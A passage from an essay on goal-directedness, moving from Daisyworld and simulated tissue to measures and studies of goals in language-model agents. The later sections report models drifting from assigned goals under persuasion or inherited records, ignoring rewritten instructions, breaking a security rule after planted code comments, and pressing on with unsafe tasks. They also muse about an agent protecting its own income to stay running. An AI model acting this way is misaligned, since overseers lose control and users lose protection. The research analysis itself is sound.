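| Maintaining itself and reproducing after a move | No, because planets don't reproduce | No, because the evolutionary algorithm does the copying |

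Daisyworld partly supports DiFrisco and Gawne. Its equations fully explain its regulation, leaving nothing for agency to explain. But it also shows that behaviour that looks goal-directed can arise without being selected for. Biologists who find such behaviour in an organism therefore still need evidence that it is an adaptation.

The planet does surprisingly well on Levin's test. Suppose an engineer wants to warm it. Brightening the sun would cool it. But if the engineer treats the daisies' preferred temperature as a set point and raises it from 22.5 °C to 25 °C, the planet's calculated temperature rises from 21.8 °C to about 24.7 °C. Describing the planet in terms of goals identifies the right thing to change, but it is still only shorthand, since the engineer could work out the same change from the equations.

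Bourrat and Barron designed their test for biological systems, and it gives an unclear answer for a planet even if we drop the requirement to reproduce. Sunlight weakens with the square of distance, so both kinds of daisy would survive if someone moved the planet slowly to anywhere between about 0.86 and 1.16 times its original distance from the sun. Moving it to 0.86 in one jump would kill them all, because even the white patches would start at about 41 °C and daisies stop growing at 40 °C. So whether Daisyworld can maintain itself after a move depends on what sort of move we consider normal for a planet.

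The striped tissue is harder for the sceptics to classify. Its networks varied, the variations were heritable, and some led to more copies than others. These are the usual conditions for adaptation, except that a person chose which networks to copy, as a dog breeder does. If this counts as selection, forming the flag is an adaptation. Repair after step 100 would then resemble the insects' eggs on the car bonnet, because it comes from a mechanism that selection favoured for something else, although the result of the repair happens to be good.

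Fulda would call the goal derivative, because designers set it from outside, as they do for a guided missile. The programmers did choose the flag's three stripes, but the label fits the evolved controller less well, because nobody designed how the cells would form those stripes.

### Facts and words

The disagreement over Daisyworld is mostly about words. Even if everyone accepted the equations and the temperatures they predict, some would still say "goal" where others say "feedback". Much of the disagreement over bacteria is similar. DiFrisco and Gawne object to an agency that mechanisms and selection can't explain, but Ball and Sultan say they don't believe in one either. The remaining question is whether the word "agency" is useful enough to justify its misleading associations.

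Other disagreements depend on facts that researchers could discover, such as whether the striped tissue can repair its flag without the program's feedback. Whether an organism's regulation evolved because it was useful depends on its evolutionary history. Comparing research teams could begin to show whether thinking in terms of goals leads to better experiments.

Fulda disagrees with Bourrat and Barron about what a good explanation is, and more data from bacteria won't settle it. Fulda thinks that explaining something by its goal is different from explaining it by its causes, and that biology needs both. Bourrat and Barron think that mechanisms could in principle explain everything, and that we mention goals to save effort. The irreducible power to stay habitable that Tugby attributes to the planet is even harder to test by experiment, because the daisies would spread in the same way whether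 or not the planet had it.

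## Measuring goals in artificial agents

Agency in living things does not yet have a unit of measurement. AI researchers have tried to create one for artificial agents by turning Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. If attributing a goal to a system is justified when it helps us predict what the system will do, we can measure goal-directedness by how much the attribution improves our predictions. The researchers' main motive is safety, because many of the harms people fear from AI involve a system that steadily pursues the wrong goal.

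### Agents and devices

An early version came from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. They compared two kinds of description. A device model lists how a system reacts to each situation. An agent model names a goal and assumes that the system usually picks one of the best moves toward it. If both kinds start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent, given the behaviour) = G / (G + D)

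where G is the probability that the agent models gave to the observed behaviour, and D is the probability that the device models gave to it.

The test used a triangle moving around a small grid containing four coloured balloons. The agent models had four possible goals, one for each balloon. The device models reacted only to the square in front of the triangle and to its last move, which still allows more than 100 trillion different devices. The table gives the misfit of each description, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the triangle's path, so a lower number is better.

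| Path | Misfit as a device | Misfit as an agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with 92% probability |

The straight path was about 940 times as probable under the agent models as under the device models. A weakness of the calculation is that it favours one description even when neither fits well, as with the random path.

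A thermostat is a borderline case for Orseau and colleagues, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple. The same seems true of a list under the bubble rule. By contrast, a network that plays the board game Go without looking ahead only reacts to the board, but describing its reactions in full would take a huge table of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short. Orseau and colleagues call the resulting probability subjective because it depends on which models an observer starts with and how likely the observer thinks each one is.

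### Goal-directedness in bits

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced the choice between agent and device with a score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better a goal-based model predicts a system's decisions than uniform guessing does. For a single decision with n options, the score is

MEG = the highest average of log₂ (p / (1/n)) that any value of β allows

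where p is the probability that the goal-based model gave to the option the system chose. The model gives each option a probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is how well that option serves the goal on average. The number β represents how reliably the imagined agent picks the better option. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always chooses the best option. "Maximum entropy" means that the model is as random as it can be for a given level of success, so it assumes nothing else about the agent.

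Suppose a mouse stands between two passages, one of which leads to cheese, and it can smell which. If it takes the right passage three times in four, the best-fitting model also gives that passage a probability of 75%. (With cheese worth 1 and no cheese worth −1, this happens at β ≈ 0.55.) Uniform guessing gives each passage 50%, so the score is

0.75 × log₂ (0.75 / 0.5) + 0.25 × log₂ (0.25 / 0.5) ≈ 0.44 − 0.25 = 0.19 bits

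A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores log₂ (1 / 0.5) = 1 bit, and one that finds it half the time scores zero. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 1 bit, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues suggest adding a minus sign for anyone who wants to distinguish pursuit from avoidance.

Scores add up over a series of decisions, so ten choices between two passages can yield up to 10 bits. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the total as the amount of evidence that a system is pursuing the goal rather than acting at random. They demonstrated the measure with simulated agents on a grid where wind sometimes blew the agents off course. When they enlarged the goal area from one square to as many as four, a perfect agent's score for reaching it fell. More ways of behaving would reach an easier goal, so reaching it is weaker evidence of pursuit.

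MacDermott and colleagues' measure compares predictions based on a goal with uniform guessing, which is easy to beat. A thermostat that always heats a cold room and never a warm one would score the full 1 bit per decision, the same as the mouse, although a description of its switch predicts its behaviour just as well. A high score therefore shows that a goal helps predict behaviour, but not that the goal is needed to predict it. Orseau and colleagues' method is stricter because it tests whether a goal predicts better than a good description without one. Levin's test of prediction and control requires the same comparison.

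### When nobody knows the goal

If we don't know a system's goal, we can try many goals and keep the one with the highest score. Unless we restrict which goals we try, almost everything will look goal-directed. For example, a mouse that always turns left, wherever the cheese is, scores zero for the goal of reaching the cheese but a full bit for the "goal" of turning left. Similarly, a mouse that follows any fixed sequence of turns gets the maximum score for the goal of making exactly those turns.

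MacDermott and colleagues deal with this by choosing in advance which outcomes a goal may concern, excluding the system's own actions. For a language model, whose actions are the words it writes, they say a score based on the text alone wouldn't be very informative. They also mention penalizing complicated goals as an alternative.

Leaving out actions doesn't fully solve the problem, because an outcome can mirror them. The outcome "ending up on the left" fits the left-turning mouse perfectly. Omitting the outcome that a system is really pursuing causes the opposite error, a misleadingly low score. An agent's score therefore depends on which outcomes we measure, just as whether the sorting lists seemed to retreat depended on how we measured progress.

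The measure also doesn't reliably distinguish means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through some intermediate state, it scores at least as high for the intermediate state as for the outcome. This is useful because an observer can find evidence of a long-term goal without waiting for the outcome. But the observer can't tell from the score whether the agent values the intermediate state for its own sake.

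### Ability and effort

An agent may also fail because it lacks the ability, however hard it tries. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore defined goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses the abilities it has:

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

If random stacking gives a 15 cm tower and a model's abilities would allow an 18 cm one, a model that builds a 17 cm tower scores 2/3 for goal-directedness, because it gains 2 of the 3 cm possible over random stacking. A model that is poor at stacking can still score 1 if it builds the tallest tower its abilities allow.

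One study tested eight language models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in a text-based world of three to five blocks. In one task, a model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks, using measurements with random errors of about 10%. It could measure as often as it liked. The researchers estimated its measuring ability with a separate task, finding the height of one block. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step toward building something. In one run, for example, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each one only once.

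Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, but most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. GPT-4o was excellent at carrying out a building plan when that was its only task, but no better than the others when it also had to make the plan. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to make it fully goal-directed.

The main weakness is that the estimate of ability assumes models use their full ability on the small tasks. A model that fell equally short of its ability on small and large tasks would therefore score 1. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on small tasks demanding less goal-directedness than large ones. Their results suggest that they are measuring something stable, because the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. The order was also similar, with some exceptions, in a test of whether models would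 rebuild a tower after it fell.

### Can anyone measure goals objectively?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such measure is objective. In their view, a score describes how well a system fits the framework a researcher used to model it, rather than a property of the system.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections are technical problems that they say could easily be fixed. For example, if both passages lead the mouse into a black hole, random behaviour looks the same as perfect pursuit of the black hole. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives zero in this case, which seems right for a measure of evidence, since nothing the mouse does could show what it wants.

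The objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. Each description fits the same run, just as "a mouse" and "a bird" both fitted the cat crouching at the mousehole, and the goal can always be described more finely.

They also argue that the mathematics breaks down when agents respond to one another. Suppose two mice compete for the cheese, and the second sees the first walk away from it. The second has to work out whether the first has a poor sense of smell or is bluffing, and the first may have planned for that. Existing methods can handle such cases only with strong assumptions, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

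Researchers have also looked for goal-directedness in a system's internal activity. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) fine-tuned copies of the language model Llama 2 7B on mathematics problems. Some copies received feedback on every token (a word or part of a word) and others on only one random token per text. Sparse feedback was a stand-in for goal-directedness, because a system with rare rewards has to plan further ahead. They then trained a probe, a small program that reads information from a network's internal activity, to tell the copies apart. The probe could do this even after training on a different set of problems, and it placed models trained on ten tokens in between. This shows that the density of feedback leaves a trace in the network, but not that models with less feedback are more goal-directed.

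Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that such probes can work in general, because different internal arrangements can produce the same goal-directed behaviour and because part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse might reliably find cheese while representing only "something yellow". To test this, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two sorting tasks and used a probe to try to identify the task from the networks' weights. The probe did no better than chance.

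That experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion. Separating two clouds of points is hardly a goal, and a network's weights are hard to interpret because many different sets of weights can perform the same task. Xu and Rivera instead probed the activity of working models. A fairer test would run all 1,000 networks on the same examples and probe their responses.

### A reply to the objectivity critique

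Every score depends on a framework, as critics point out, but it isn't arbitrary. Two laboratories that agree on the candidate goals and outcomes should agree on an agent's score, just as observers who measure a car's speed relative to the same reference, such as the road or another car, get the same number. However, physicists know how to convert a speed from one reference to another, while nobody has a rule for converting a score for the goal "cheese" into one for the goal "food".

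Experiments can also help answer many questions about how to describe a goal. We can replace the cheese with a yellow sponge, or put the cheese where the mouse can only eat it later. These tests won't narrow the possible descriptions to one, but they can rule out the ones that matter for a given purpose. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures may be useful if researchers state their assumptions.

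Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the best answer so far to the problem of judging an agent by the observer's picture of the world. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, they judged an agent's moves against the agent's own picture. The language model GPT-OSS-20B had to reach a marked square on grids from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15. A probe of its internal activity labelled the squares as wall, open, goal and so on, with about 70% accuracy. The decoded maps were imprecise, but even on the largest grids they placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their real positions on average.

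On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on the decoded map, which suggests that the model was often moving sensibly towards the goal's location on that map. This kind of evidence can distinguish an agent with a mistaken belief from one that isn't pursuing the goal, which behaviour alone can't do.

The evidence is still incomplete. In open areas two of the four moves are often correct, so some of the model's mistakes would fit a slightly wrong map by chance. Comparing the decoded maps with random maps that are equally inaccurate would show how many. Across all moves, the real grid predicted the model's choices slightly better than the decoded map did. About 87% of moves were correct on the real grid and 83% on the decoded map. Allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal reversed this result, but it also lets more moves count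 as correct. When the researchers directly changed the model's internal activity, its moves changed only if they intervened at every layer at once, so it is unclear whether the model uses the information decoded by the probe to choose its moves.

The model also pursued a key that it had not been asked to collect. When the researchers put the key on a grid without a door, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. Blood platelets that form a clot on a fatty plaque are similar, because in both cases a marker that is usually useful triggers the response in the wrong place.

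### Keeping a goal under pressure

A score from one setting is useful for safety only if it helps predict behaviour in other settings. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives mathematical limits on how well anyone can predict an agent's behaviour in new environments from its past behaviour alone, even if the agent acts on an internal model of the world. Experiments with language models show that this matters in practice.

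In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions set a goal, such as maximizing profit, and news stories and emails then pushed the model toward a competing one, such as cutting emissions. The researchers measured drift as the drop under pressure in the share of the budget that went to the assigned goal. A model that normally put 80% into suitable stocks but only 60% under pressure had a drift of 0.2.

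All four models drifted from their goals. When the instructions merely stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. Telling the model that the stated goal was its only one reduced drift significantly. With these instructions and some added software support, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its goal over more than 100,000 tokens.

Some newer models keep to their goal under pressure but continue an older model's drift when they take over its run. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, with profit as the goal. Over 30 steps of pressure, the newer models showed practically no drift, while the older GPT-4o mini did. Each newer model then received the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and took over for ten steps. Qwen3-235B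 and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently went back to maximizing profit.

In a longer test, the instructions told the model to minimize emissions first and then switch to profit. GPT-4o mini again made the early decisions. Most of the newer models responded to the new goal by buying profitable stocks with new money, but kept the old stocks that no longer fitted it. Only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered completely within ten steps. However, behavior caused by unclear instructions can look like drift. GPT-5-mini recovered fully from GPT-4o mini's record only when its instructions said explicitly that the budget included stocks it already held.

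Menon and colleagues also rewrote a model's original instructions partway through a run, changing the goal from profit to emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually kept pursuing profit. We could call this strong persistence toward the old goal or a failure to adopt the new one, depending on whether we think the goal belongs to the agent or to whoever sets it. The same question came up with the striped tissue when its target changed.

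Training can give an agent a goal that competes with its instructions. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule to follow over 12 programming tasks and placed comments in the code that argued against it. One rule was to save time by skipping a security check. When the comments favoured security, GPT-5 mini obeyed this rule at first but broke it in every run by the ninth task. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, it rarely broke the rule. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, drifted away from a rule that protected users' privacy.

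GPT-5 mini's goal-directedness collapsed when measured against its instructions, but the same decisions look like increasingly determined pursuit when measured against security. Saebo and colleagues tested the causes only to a limited extent, and their rules forced an artificial choice between two values, so the results don't show how strongly a model holds a value in general. They do show that someone who can add comments to the code can exploit those values.

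More goal-directedness isn't always better. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested agents that operate a computer on tasks that were unsafe, unclear or impossible, such as creating a 20,000-gigabyte storage area. On average, the agents showed an intention to press on in 80.8% of cases. The lowest rates were 63.3% for Claude Opus 4 and 65.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. This is compatible with Everitt and colleagues' finding that models often make too little effort, because a model can do a task carelessly and also fail to check whether it should do the task at all. A single number for goal-directedness would hide one problem or the other.

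### What the brainless systems add

Like Daisyworld and the Lenia patterns, an AI system could pursue an outcome without a separate part that represents that outcome. A network may therefore still behave as if it had a goal even if researchers search it for a stored one and find nothing. Finding a stored target also doesn't show that the network will pursue it reliably, since the sorting rule that stores targets recovers less reliably than the rule that stores none.

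The control runs proposed for the striped tissue also suggest a way to study a goal that may be stored in several places, by holding one source constant and changing another. A language-model agent can draw its goal from its instructions, its training or the record of its past actions. Menon and colleagues changed the instructions while keeping the record, then did the reverse. Some models followed the record in both cases, so the text of their past decisions was acting as a store for the goal.

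A system that is robust under the conditions it was selected in may not be robust under others, as with the Lenia patterns and the simulated face. Some language models kept to their goal through 30 steps of persuasion but departed from it when given another model's bad record. A claim that an AI agent keeps to its goal therefore needs to list the perturbations tested, just as a claim about a tissue does.

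The analogy with language models fails in several ways. A Lenia rule produces its patterns and can't take on a different goal by request, whereas a language model can pursue a goal that someone describes to it for the first time. A language model can also state the goal and argue about it, so an email can disturb its pursuit of the goal by giving it reasons to change the goal. No daisy or simulated cell faces this kind of disturbance.

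Language models also seem to look ahead, unlike the brainless systems. Arghal and colleagues trained a second probe to predict the model's coming moves from its activity. Before the model began its written reasoning, the probe predicted the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of runs, compared with about 0.1% by guessing. After the reasoning, the probe's accuracy on the next move rose from 42% to 66%, but it was worse at predicting longer plans. The plans are short and only weakly detectable, but the bubble rule has nothing comparable.

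The brainless systems have an advantage as evidence because researchers can read their rules directly. For example, anyone can read the bubble rule and prove that the list will become sorted. Researchers have to infer how a language model works from probes and experiments, so it is much harder to find an explanation of its behavior without goals, like the one for the clusters in the sorting lists.

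### Goals of their own

Even if a machine pursues a goal reliably, the goal may not be its own. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, argue that any agency a machine appears to have comes from the people who made it. In their view, only cells and organisms built from them are agents. Unlike machines, organisms make their own parts and descend from earlier organisms. They also have to find food and avoid being eaten, so it matters to them whether their actions succeed. Soto and Sonnenschein ask whether an AI system or its creator would judge if the system's action had succeeded.

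None of the simulated systems has a goal of its own by this standard. Daisyworld would not meet it even if it were a real ecosystem, because Soto and Sonnenschein hold that ecosystems contain agents but are not agents themselves.

Soto and Sonnenschein are right that present AI systems don't maintain or reproduce themselves, so these systems also fail the self-maintenance test. Their claim that agency depends on the particular materials of living things is less clear. They point out that software can run on different hardware, while an organism's functions are inseparable from what it is made of. But this describes known agents, and it doesn't show that an agent made of something else is impossible.

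The claim that a machine's goals belong to its makers also fits some cases better than others. The goal of maximizing the fund's profit clearly came from a person. But nobody wanted GPT-OSS-20B to pursue a useless key, so if that was a goal, it wasn't its makers' goal. Soto and Sonnenschein could reply that it was a malfunction, not a goal. Their practical conclusion that people are to blame for the harm AI does can hold even if the claim about ownership is wrong, because people can be responsible for harm they didn't want, as a dog's owner may be for a bite.

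*A Matter of Time* separates goal-directedness from agency. It counts a system as goal-directed if the system tends to maintain the conditions for its own continued existence. To count as an agent, the system must also anticipate possible futures and adjust its interactions with its surroundings accordingly, and this anticipation must arise from its own organization. Returning to a preferred state isn't enough for either, because flames, hurricanes and thermostats also settle into stable states.

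The account doesn't rule out machine agency as firmly as Soto and Sonnenschein do. An artefact's purpose comes from outside it, but on this account that isn't enough to separate every organism from every possible machine. A language model can also meet one of the account's conditions without meeting another. GPT-OSS-20B shows some anticipation in its plans, but reaching the marked square does nothing to keep it running, whereas a bacterium maintains itself whether or not it anticipates much.

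A company could try to supply what is missing by making an agent earn the money for its own computing time and switching it off when the money ran out. The agent would then have something to lose and might learn to protect its income. But the company would still decide what earned money, just as the programmers of the striped tissue decided which patterns would feed the cells. And although the agent would need its earnings to keep running, it wouldn't make or repair its own hardware.
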